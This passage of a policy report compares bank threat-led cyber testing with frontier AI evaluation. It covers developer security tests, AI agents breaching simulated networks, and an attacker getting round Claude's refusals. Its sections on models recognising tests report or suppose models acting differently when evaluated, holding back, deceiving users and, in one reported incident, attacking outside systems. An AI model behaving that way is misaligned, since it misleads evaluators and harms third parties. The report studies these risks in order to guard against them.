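| 13 July 2026 (took effect) | Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations, Oracle Corporation UK |
| 17 November 2026 (announced) | BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions, Form3 UK |

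Anthropic and OpenAI are missing from this list too. Google, which develops its own frontier models, is a partial exception because its cloud arm is on the list. But oversight covers only particular services that matter to the whole financial system, so Google Cloud's designation does not by itself bring Google's models under supervision. The same applies to models that banks reach through Amazon or Microsoft. British regulators therefore oversee the companies that host many of the models more closely than the companies that decide who may use them.

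This gap is defensible because the regime is meant for services whose failure would harm many firms at once, and a model that a bank uses to search for flaws may not meet that standard yet. The Treasury expects the list to stay short, but the law does not limit its length. Six months is a long time in AI development, but the Treasury designates companies, which change more slowly than their models.

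Regulators can require designated companies to run scenario tests, report incidents to the regulators and affected firms, assess themselves, and undergo outside expert reviews, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. Scenario tests are more like stress tests than covert attacks. Financial firms remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The regulators have not settled who pays, and a consultation on recovering their costs runs until 19 January 2027, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

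Lindhafen's host, which serves twelve banks, would probably be too small for either list. Bailey told Parliament's Treasury Committee in July that authorities must also consider the resilience of important suppliers below the threshold, some of which serve several sectors. Neither regime reaches those suppliers directly, although they are central to the future scenario in which shared dependencies worry the Bank most.

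### Stress tests and sector exercises

If authorities can't safely break a shared supplier, they can ask institutions what they would do if it failed. The main European example so far is the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test, which asked 109 banks to suppose that an attack had got past all their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks answered a questionnaire on how they would respond. Twenty-eight of them also had to carry out an actual recovery of their systems, and supervisors visited them.

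The ECB found that banks had general plans for response and recovery, but many needed to get better at meeting their own recovery targets, assessing their dependence on critical suppliers and estimating their losses. The test covered far more banks than a round of threat-led tests could. But each bank reported on its own recovery, so the results couldn't show whether there would have been enough outside engineers if all 109 banks had needed them on the same day.

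The British tests pay more attention to these connections. The table draws on the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*.

| Test | Assumed disruption | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| CST22 | Damaged data in a retail payment scheme | Firms should plan to soften the effects, for example by offering credit, as well as find other ways to pay; the industry needs good coordination |
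| CST24 | Disruption to wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another | Firms should better understand their own part in financial stability, and what happens when they disconnect from one another |
| CORST26 | Disruption at a cloud company and other third parties | Due in summer 2027 |

In CST24, firms supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The Bank used the test to explore how a disruption could become a financial crisis through direct losses, interdependent operations or a loss of confidence. The finding on disconnection is an example of what no bank can learn alone. When one firm has an intruder, the others may protect themselves by cutting their links to it. If they all do so at once, they may stop more payments than the intruder could. Lindhafen's analyst considered only Lindhafen's customers before asking to disconnect the payment gateway.

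Firms restoring services have to decide which transactions go first, and they might worry that prioritising systemically important payments would breach their duty to treat customers fairly. CST24 also led the FCA to clarify how that duty applies to transactions that matter for financial stability, which a red team's report would have been very unlikely to do.

The Bank launched the CORST26 stress test in April, two months before the export-control episode. The test's scenario is aligned with that of SIMEX26, a sector exercise. Its outline mentions cloud and third-party disruption but not the loss of a frontier model.

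All three tests rely on what participants say they would do. Systemic firms take part voluntarily and in rotation, although the Bank also plans to invite unregulated companies, which could include suppliers, as observers and advisers. The findings of CORST26 will also arrive more than a year after its launch, and attackers will have remained active in the meantime.

### Rebuilding systems or standing in for them

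The Bank of England is planning tests of simultaneous disruption. It is also considering whether to expect more of the systems on which financial stability depends, and mentions two options.

The first is a bare-metal rebuild. A firm wipes its machines, or uses new ones, and reinstalls everything from the operating system up in an isolated environment. This takes longer than restoring a backup, but it is safer if the intruder may already have been present when the backup was made. The second is a stand-in facility, a separate system that provides a minimum service while the main one is down. Lindhafen's might handle only instant payments below €500 and show customers their last confirmed balance.

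Both options would help against an unforeseen attacker, because they don't depend on how the attacker got in. Both can also reproduce the original problem. A stand-in that runs the same payment software as the main system has the same flaw, just as Gracie's mirrored data centres shared the same corrupted data. If twelve banks share one stand-in to save money, it becomes another common supplier and needs enough capacity to serve them all at once. A stress test could check that capacity, and a threat-led test could check whether an intruder in the main system can reach the stand-in.

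Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Bank will also consider whether the industry needs more joint arrangements, from information sharing to coordinated recovery. Firms now mostly plan their own recovery, and plans that look sound separately may all rely on the same engineers.

### Three scenarios from the ESRB

The ESRB illustrates its concerns with three invented scenarios. It doesn't estimate how likely they are, but together they are useful for checking the claim that sector-wide tests should come first.

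In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI to rob smaller banks, investment firms and companies that handle crypto-assets. Larger institutions hold up well, but one small bank fails and several crypto companies go bankrupt. No single attack threatens the financial system, but over time customers move their deposits from small banks to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small ones. Most of these victims would never have had to undergo a threat-led test, because the rules select institutions for their importance. Smaller firms often depend heavily on outside software, so testing their suppliers might protect more of them than testing the firms themselves.

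In the second scenario, which involves espionage, the intelligence services of a few powerful states use the best AI models to gain lasting access to large European banks and public authorities. Within three months they are inside most of them. Payments continue as normal, and banks dismiss the oddities they notice in their systems as noise, while their foreign competitors profit from the stolen information. This scenario supports the existing tests, because a patient red team inside one large bank is the best way to find out whether analysts would take those oddities seriously. A stress test that assumes an outage would not help, because this scenario has none.

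Only the third closely fits the sector-wide view. A state obtains a powerful model and secretly prepares attacks on payment, clearing and settlement systems, while intelligence agencies expect it to strike military targets. When the state fears discovery, it attacks all these systems at once, spreads false information to frighten the public, and leaks the model so that criminals and activists can join in. The market infrastructures' backup arrangements can't cope. Testing each infrastructure separately would still be worthwhile, since the attacker has to get in somewhere. But those tests wouldn't show how authorities should decide which system to restore first, or what they should tell customers who have heard that their savings are gone.

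Replacing deep tests of single banks with sector exercises would leave institutions poorly prepared for espionage. The argument for sector-wide testing is stronger if the exercises supplement those tests, which raises the question of how far suppliers can be tested at all.

### Suppliers that supervisors cannot easily reach

A large cloud provider serves hospitals, airlines and governments as well as banks. A financial supervisor can accept some risk to bank customers for the sake of safer banks, but it has no mandate to accept risk to hospital patients. Article 26(4) reduces that risk by letting the provider hire the testers and by replacing many tests with one, but a red team that reaches the infrastructure that all customers share could still accidentally damage any customer's systems.

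Testers can lower the risk by attacking a part of the service that only banks use, or a copy that the supplier builds for the test. Lindhafen's host could set up a fictional thirteenth bank on its normal systems and let the red team try to move from there towards the other twelve, with orders to stop at the boundary. This would test whether the host keeps its customers' systems separate, which is probably the most important thing to know about it. A separate copy would be safer still, but would reveal less about how alert the host's staff are.

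A provider's location can also limit oversight. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that European regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. To secure a point of contact, DORA requires a critical provider from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary there within a year if institutions are to keep using it. The overseer may also inspect premises abroad, but only if the provider consents and the foreign authority doesn't object. A subsidiary can answer questions, pay fines and arrange tests of the services it runs, but it could not have kept Anthropic's models available in June, because an American legal order binds the parent company regardless of its European contracts.

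No form of testing changes that. Beforehand, authorities can only find out how institutions would manage without the supplier. Stress tests do this reasonably well, and they don't require the supplier's consent or put its other customers at risk.

A supplier's refusal is therefore less damaging than it first appears. If a supplier won't let a red team in, supervisors can assume in the next stress test that it fails badly, and banks that can't show otherwise would have to plan for that. The expense would give them a reason to press for a pooled test or to favour suppliers that allow one. Smaller suppliers may be easier to persuade. Lindhafen and the other eleven banks could begin by spending a day with their host, working through a scenario in which all their payment systems had failed that morning and asking which three banks would get the engineers.

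## The case for using financial testing as a model for AI evaluation

Lindhafen and its host can prepare for an AI attacker, but they can't influence which models are available to attackers. By the time a bank learns what a new model can do, the developer has often released it. Some people therefore want outsiders to test frontier models and their developers before release, much as supervisors have outsiders test banks. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* describes this as pushing safety controls "further upstream", from a model's users to its developer.

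### Who wants AI developers tested, and on what terms

Andrew Bailey has pressed this point harder than any other financial authority. In *Growth and regulation*, a speech to London's financial industry on 14 July 2026, Bailey (2026) called for "much stronger co-ordination of testing of frontier models" before their wide release. He said the coordination had to be international because countries share too many systems for any one of them to isolate itself. Public authorities would test first, and he thought Britain was well placed because of AISI. Testing would then extend to critical national infrastructure, which includes banks. Bailey didn't say whether infrastructure operators would examine the model itself or use it to look for flaws in their own systems. Using it to look for flaws would give them a head start on repairs.

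Nine days later, Bailey (2026) wrote in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank makes banks prove their resilience through stress tests and penetration tests, and that for the same reasons it wants coordinated tests of models before wider deployment. In August, Bailey wrote to the G20 finance ministers as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally. He warned that many jurisdictions have no protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to The National (2026). In its own summary, the Board asks authorities only for "appropriate steps" (FSB, 2026).

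By the end of September, Bailey was also worried about models that help to improve themselves. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) quotes a letter in which Bailey wrote that this "closed loop" reduces society's ability to oversee the models and intervene. Bailey wanted regulators to agree on a way to do both. But *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (Harding, 2026) reports that Bailey also thinks understanding and controlling these systems must come before regulating them. The speech and the letter to the newspaper include no penalties, pass mark or new institution.

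The heads of the AI companies have been more specific. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on the day of Bailey's speech. It proposes an American standards body, funded mostly by the industry, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, and the body would review them for cyber security, biological threats, signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. The review would be voluntary at first, but once the method was shown to work, a model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

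*Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had suggested a month earlier that the government supervise AI roughly as it supervises aviation, according to SiliconANGLE. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before public release and wanted a body that could restrict access to the most dangerous ones.

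Amodei's November proposals, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, go further than Hassabis's. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

None of these plans copies threat-led testing. Hassabis borrows from finance, but his model is FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes FINRA as an industry-funded, self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and would reportedly supervise the new AI body too. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) explains that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority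 to delegate powers to a self-regulator. That makes the SEC a legally convenient choice, but it is little evidence that a securities regulator could judge a test of biological hazards.

Unlike a threat-led test, Hassabis's plan also has a pass mark. Lindhafen receives its attestation whether or not the red team reaches the payment gateway, so the bank loses little by letting the testers find everything. A developer whose launch depends on the result has a strong reason to train its model specifically to pass the test.

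Banks' capital stress tests, which check whether a bank could absorb heavy losses, are a closer parallel. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Randall Kroszner, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said approvingly that most banks now get an A because they know how to achieve it. A bank that holds more capital to pass the test is safer, but an AI model that has learned the test questions may not be.

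### Testing the company or testing the model

"Testing AI" can mean simulating an attack on the developer's organisation or examining what its model can do. The two need different testers and timetables, and experience from financial testing is much more useful for testing the organisation.

Take Brannock, a fictional developer whose newest model is not yet public. It has offices, staff, suppliers and a security team, as a bank does. A red team could attack it under nearly the same rules as Lindhafen, with three flags:

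- **Theft of the model:** copy a dummy file, as large as the model's parameters, from the servers that store them to a computer outside the company.
- **Misuse of internal access:** use an ordinary engineer's login to run the unreleased model without its safeguards, on a harmless task.
- **Containment:** send a message to the internet from the isolated network where Brannock tests its models. An ordinary program would take the model's place, so a failure would release nothing dangerous.

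In each case, the test would measure whether Brannock's security staff noticed and how they responded. The size of the dummy file matters because a very large transfer is one of the things they should notice.

A test of the model would instead assess how much it could help a criminal break into a bank or a terrorist make a weapon, and whether it would do harm by itself. Evaluators give the model tasks under controlled conditions and record the results. They may run it with its safeguards on, to see what a customer could obtain, or off, to see what someone who stole the model could obtain.

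The table compares the two with a bank's threat-led test, feature by feature.

| Feature of the bank test | Test of the developer | Test of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Transfers: the law can list developers, as it lists banks | Transfers, but the duty must apply to each major release |
| Scoping | Transfers: parameter storage, internal access and test networks replace critical functions | Partly: evaluators choose hazards instead of business services |
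| Threat intelligence | Transfers: thieves and spies have a record | Partly: past misuse is a guide to familiar hazards only |
| Accredited testers | Transfers: experienced red teams can do much of the work | Partly: few evaluators have a long record |
| Secrecy | Transfers: the security team doesn't know about the test | Partly: nobody tells the model, but it may work it out |
| Live systems | Transfers, with dummy files and harmless tasks | Mostly fails: dangerous abilities call for isolation |
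| Remediation | Transfers | Partly: a developer can add safeguards or delay release, but cannot recall open weights |
| Attestation | Transfers | Partly: it soon describes an old model |
| Mutual recognition | Partly: governments may treat a laboratory's defences as a national secret | Transfers well in principle: customers in many countries use the same model |

Most of the public proposals focus on the last column. Hassabis would have the standards body test models, but would only encourage developers to maintain strong internal security and vet key staff. Gracie's argument about banks also applies to AI developers. An audit can confirm that Brannock has an alarm on its parameter storage, but not that anyone would respond if it went off at night.

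Time is another reason to separate the two. A company's habits change over years, so a test of Brannock's security every year or two would remain informative. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the most advanced models have a shelf life of only two or three months. If a test of a model took sixteen months, as Lindhafen's did, the developer could have replaced the model five to eight times before the attestation arrived. Even the twelve-week (84-day) attack phase would fit only near the upper end of the wait Amodei proposes.

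### Institutions and laws at the end of 2026

Bailey praises Britain's AISI more than any other public evaluator. It tests models from several developers and publishes many of its results, including the estimates of cyber ability that supervisors now cite. Its weakness is that it depends on access to models owned mostly by American companies. City AM has reported that the White House told the large AI companies to hold models back from AISI.

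The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May, when OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with it. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

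In June, the American government went beyond testing AI models and moved to limit who could use them. The export-control directive that cut European institutions off from Anthropic's models followed concern about a way to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's public model, that might have let users search for software flaws. Crisanto and colleagues report that the government lifted the directive after Anthropic added a safeguard against that method. Later that month, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first such request before a launch.

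In the Anthropic episode, the finding, the repair and the return to the market all happened within three weeks, much faster than any bank test. But Anthropic had no published standard to work towards, and its customers had no warning.

The United States now has a more regular process for evaluating advanced models. The White House completed a voluntary framework in the summer and decided to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the framework reportedly applies to proprietary models, which would exclude the open-weight models that many attackers use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft and reportedly secured the freedom to keep comparing versions of a model during development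 without government interference.

The EU has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information about a model or access to evaluate it. It can also require safeguards, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and ask for a model to be withdrawn from the market. The Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out these powers and how outside evaluation is meant to support them.

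Much of the detail is in a code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. For models that pose systemic risks, the code calls for qualified independent evaluators, the equivalent of external testers in banking, in addition to the developer's own tests. Developers send any outside reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Commission has yet to settle who is qualified but plans to propose criteria.

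The finance rules would be a poor template for those criteria. They require a red team manager with five years' experience, but the two best-known public institutes for evaluating frontier models are only about three years old. A practical test might work better. Candidates could examine a model with known weaknesses, and the authority could check how many they find.

The Commission also notes that most leading evaluators are outside the EU. It therefore plans to support an EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cyber security and may cover other hazards such as biology. Its reports will inform the developer and the AI Office, much as a red team's report informs a bank and its supervisor. A favourable report won't certify that a model is lawful, because the capacity won't be a conformity assessment body. A separate EU platform, due by the end of 2026, will let infrastructure operators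 test AI as a defensive tool on cyber ranges. It isn't meant to check whether models comply with the act.

An Illinois law of July 2026 comes closest to requiring a test of the developer as an organisation. It is the first state law in America to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits will be more frequent than European banks' threat-led tests, which take place every three years, but an audit is not a simulated attack. Banks already had many audits when London's regulators introduced tests that simulate attacks. The Illinois audits could become a foundation for such tests of AI developers, as routine security checks are in finance.

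Experience in finance suggests that a voluntary scheme can prepare the way for a law. In the seven years between the launch of TIBER-EU and DORA's legal requirement to test, authorities learned, for example, how long an attack phase needs to be. Hassabis hopes to move from voluntary to mandatory AI testing "quickly", which would leave less time to learn which evaluations are predictive.

### A model has no security team inside it

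Lindhafen's test mainly measured the bank's defences. The red team played a realistic intruder, and the supervisors learned how the bank's staff reacted. A model on a cyber range is in the red team's position. The evaluators keep the target fixed and measure the attacker, so they learn nothing about detection, escalation or recovery. Such a result is therefore not the developer's equivalent of a threat-led test.

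Supporters of the analogy can reply that a commercial model does have defenders, because its developer filters requests, watches for suspicious patterns and closes accounts. Crisanto and colleagues report that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. They also describe how Claude refused some requests from the attacker who broke into Mexican government agencies, and how the attacker got round the refusals. A financial red team would recognise a control that works several times and then fails against a persistent attacker.

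Brannock could test these defences covertly. Red-teamers would open twenty ordinary customer accounts, pose as a criminal gang and ask the model to help them exploit a flaw in a program made only for the test. The staff who monitor misuse would not know about the test, but a small control team would, and could stop them from reporting the "gang" to the police. After six weeks, Brannock would know how much help the testers got before it closed their accounts, and whether they could open new ones.

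This would be a real threat-led test, with a blue team and a purple teaming stage. But it would examine the service Brannock sells, and an open-weight model comes with no such service. Once people can run a model on their own computers, nobody monitors their requests, and they can often remove its built-in refusals. Evaluators then have to measure what the model can do without safeguards, which is a capability test that takes little from banking's methods.

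Hassabis would include open-weight models in the review if they reach the frontier, but the standards body would keep updating the threshold for what counts as frontier. An open-weight model six months behind the best could therefore be exempt, even though an equally capable model needed a full review half a year earlier. In the European regime, a bank whose failure would still do serious harm cannot leave merely because larger banks have grown faster. AI evaluators could apply the same rule by tying some thresholds to the harm a model can do, regardless of how it ranks against other models.

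### Threat intelligence without past attacks

Lindhafen's intelligence provider could study gangs that had robbed other banks. Similar evidence exists for some AI hazards. In its study of the banned accounts, Anthropic matched 13,873 actions to 482 known attack techniques. An evaluator could use those records to build a realistic test of cyber misuse. Stealing a model's parameters would also resemble other industrial espionage closely enough for ordinary intelligence methods to work.

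No comparable record exists of a model helping to design a new pathogen or quietly weakening its successor's safeguards. A threat intelligence provider that required documented cases could not write scenarios for such hazards until after the first disaster. European bank tests allow one scenario without evidence of a real attacker, but in a test of a new model, most scenarios might have to be of that kind.

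AI evaluators usually avoid this problem by starting with abilities. They identify the steps a person would need to take to cause a certain harm, then test whether the model can supply the difficult ones. A pathogen evaluation does not need a known terrorist group if specialists agree on where amateurs normally fail. This approach works less well for harm a model might cause on its own initiative, because experts disagree about what the steps would be.

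Scenarios without evidence also bring back the problem of frightening but implausible attackers, which the European limit is meant to control. A developer could fairly object if an evaluator delayed its product over a danger nobody had shown to be possible. The authority could address this by requiring evaluators to state in advance what result would show that the danger is absent or remote.

The record of incidents is also growing. Lyon reports that OpenAI paused testing of its most advanced model in September after the model had breached Australia's public healthcare system. An intelligence report could now include a model under test attacking outsiders as a documented case, which would have been speculative a year earlier. However, developers hold most of the relevant logs, so an outside provider would depend on the company under test for its best evidence, whereas a bank's provider gets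 much of its material elsewhere.

### Models that recognise a test

Financial authorities hide a test from the blue team because people who expect an attack behave differently. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, but evaluators cannot solve this problem by telling only five people about the test, because the test itself can contain clues. Invented company names, unusually tidy computers or a task with an obvious scoring rule may all reveal that the situation is not real.

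*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. The best of the models, all now well over a year old, was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given one example of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a concern for banks because agents are what they have most reason to fear.

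A model that recognises a test makes the result misleading only if it then acts differently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model deceives its users in 5% of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and never deceives in those. Evaluators would see deception in only 1% of their tests, a fifth of the real rate, and might approve the model on that basis.

Bailey told the Treasury Committee that AI developers say their models learn to cheat, lie and cover things up. This is a reason to check whether models do so strategically during evaluations, though it doesn't show that they do.

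A test can establish that a model is dangerous more firmly than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it detected the simulation, but a failure may mean either that it lacks the ability or that it held back. A pass mark therefore relies on the weaker kind of evidence, because a model passes by failing to break in.

Hassabis proposes that the standards body write tests that developers have never seen. That would stop developers from training a model on the questions, but the model may recognise a new test as a test just as easily as an old one. Evaluators need other methods to prevent that, such as making test tasks as untidy as real work or mixing them with real tasks. They can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and Hassabis wants developers to keep that reasoning readable. None of these methods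 can guarantee that the model was unaware of the test, but a bank's test manager can't guarantee that every analyst was unaware either.

Bank testers rely most on working on live systems. Testing an AI model this way would make its surroundings convincing because they would be real, but it would also let a dangerous model do real damage. A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. In some cyber security tests this year, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation discounted signs that they were attacking real companies, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

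Purple teaming causes a further difficulty. At Lindhafen, the red team explained every step to the defenders afterwards, and the bank became safer. If evaluators explain every step to a developer, the developer can fix the weakness, but it can also train the next model on the test, perhaps without meaning to. The evaluators then have to write a new one. Hassabis expects to update the tests about every three months, at least initially, and to replace any that are outdated or too easy. An evaluator could also disclose half of its tasks and keep the other half secret to test the next model. If the next model improved only on the disclosed half, it had probably learned those tasks.

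### Who gets to read the findings

Bank supervisors keep the results of individual tests confidential. When the Treasury Committee wrote to the Bank of England in June about frontier AI and cyber security, Bailey replied that some information about individual firms' preparedness was supervisory and could not be made public, and he gave an overall assessment instead. Confidentiality is sensible for banks because a list of Lindhafen's unrepaired weaknesses would be most useful to criminals, and its customers can rely on a supervisor who has read the list and can act on it.

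The same arrangement suits a test of Brannock's security, for the same reason, but it suits a test of the model much less well. Lindhafen may not be Brannock's customer, but criminals may still use Brannock's model against it. To write a realistic attacker profile, the bank's intelligence provider needs to know roughly what the model can do. Averages wouldn't help either, because so few companies build frontier models. The Bank of England can describe common weaknesses from thirteen bank tests without exposing any of the banks, whereas an average of three developers would either reveal which developer was which or provide almost no information.

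The United States is moving towards secrecy about its AI evaluations. In June, the White House cited national security and told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* is more cautious. Drawing on The Wall Street Journal, it says CAISI was expected to continue its internal evaluations but might not be able to share them with the public.

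Officials do have reason to keep some details secret. A report that explained how to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards before Anthropic had fixed the weakness would have shown attackers how to do it. But evaluators can withhold the method and still publish the result. A short public statement could give the model version, the hazards covered, the level of ability found and whether the safeguards held. AISI already publishes figures on how far models get through a simulated attack without explaining how to repeat it on a real company.

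The public statement about an AI model's evaluation would have to include the findings. A bank's attestation leaves out whether the red team reached its flags, and the public could learn only that an evaluation had taken place if a model's statement did the same.

### One test for many countries

The international coordination Bailey calls for corresponds to mutual recognition in finance, which spares banks duplicate tests. The case for mutual recognition is even stronger for AI models, because a developer can release the same model everywhere on the same day, while Lindhafen's branches may use different systems in different countries. Full evaluations in ten countries would cost much more than one and might delay a useful defensive tool.

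"The same model" still needs a careful definition. Crisanto and colleagues explain that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. An evaluation of Fable 5, the public version, would therefore be a poor guide to what selected customers can do with Mythos 5 or what a thief could do with a stolen copy. A certificate that other countries could use would have to name the version, the safeguards, the tools available to the model and the computing budget. If the developer changed any of these substantially, the authorities would need to decide whether the certificate still applied.

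Trust between governments is a larger obstacle. European bank supervisors share a handbook and can see one another's test findings. The American framework for models is closed to governments outside the process, even allies, so a British or German authority cannot tell what an American review covered. Each government also has an interest in learning about a powerful model first, for its intelligence services as well as its banks. The EU plans to have its own evaluators partly because it depends on American reviews.

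Authorities could begin with less than full recognition by agreeing on one shared set of cyber tasks, running it separately and comparing the results, while keeping their most sensitive tests to themselves. If AISI and CAISI got similar results for the same model, other countries would have some reason to trust either institute. If the results differed, the institutes would at least find out before release, when the developer could still delay it.

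## How well AI agents attack defended networks

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in every run they completed. Nobody was watching the network during those runs. Lindhafen employs analysts to watch for intruders, and the main open question about AI attackers is how much difference such analysts would make. If they would catch an AI agent quickly, the case for redesigning the tests is much weaker.

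### The newest result

Zero Energy imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its three separate groups of Windows accounts and machines (corporate, management and research), a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that blocks malicious programs. The American security company SpecterOps helped AISI build the network, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately weak route for the models to find.

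Each model started without a login on a computer connected to the network. It had to recover the main administrator's password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) from the research part of the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11.

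GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one, and does not show how long human attackers would need.

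How the models got in may matter more to banks than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Verizon found that criminals mostly used AI for familiar techniques, but its data came from weaker models.

Several features of the test made the task easier than an attack on a bank. AISI turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions. It also disabled Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes logins harder to steal, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. The machines lacked the most recent patches. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. In a threat-led test this would count as a leg-up, like the contractor's login that Lindhafen's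 red team received. The result is therefore better evidence of what an AI attacker can do once inside a network than of whether it can get in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

Zero Energy is also small, with no cloud services, real users or systems left over from earlier decades. A bank's network would give an attacker much more to search through, but also more mistakes to exploit, such as the password that Lindhafen's administrator left in a script. The models had no internet access and nobody to guide them. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and Zorz reports that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve it.

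### What the different tests measure

Researchers measure AI attackers in three main ways, and each leaves out something that matters to a bank.

| Kind of test | The model's task | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated challenge | Solve one self-contained problem, such as breaking a badly encrypted file | Finding a weak point in a large network and combining many steps |
| Exploit benchmark | Turn a flaw in software into a working exploit | Reaching the software and deciding what to do afterwards |
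| Cyber range | Break through a simulated network of many machines | Usually real users, defenders and any penalty for setting off alarms |

Isolated challenges are becoming too easy for the best models. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in success rates from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. AISI still uses such challenges, sorted by the experience a person would need, from a novice with some technical background to a specialist with ten years in the field. It has many more challenges than ranges, so it considers the challenges stronger evidence for comparing two models. Its 4.7-month doubling estimate also comes from such challenges.

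Exploit benchmarks are closer to the race between patches and attackers. In the first published results from ExploitGym, from spring 2026, the two best models produced working exploits for 157 and 120 of the 898 cases, or about 17% and 13%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, possibly because it had learned about the older flaws in training. The lower score is more relevant to a bank rushing to install newly released patches.

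*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, describes a harder test. It used current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also discovered zero-days in a widely used database system and in an up-to-date mobile device. It took control of part of a common browser, but the testers had switched off the sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an attack.

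Irregular had sorted the challenges by expected difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but 30% of the "medium" ones, and none of the "elite" ones, the top category. Human estimates of difficulty are therefore an imperfect guide to what will stop a model. This is a problem for banks that postpone a repair because they think the flaw is too hard to exploit.

### From a weak network to a hardened one

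AISI's ranges show how much changed between spring and autumn. In each run, a model works alone towards a goal until it succeeds, gets stuck or uses up its budget.

| Range | Design | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network with about 20 machines; a planned attack of 32 steps that would take an expert roughly 20 hours | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
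| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; GPT-5.5: none |
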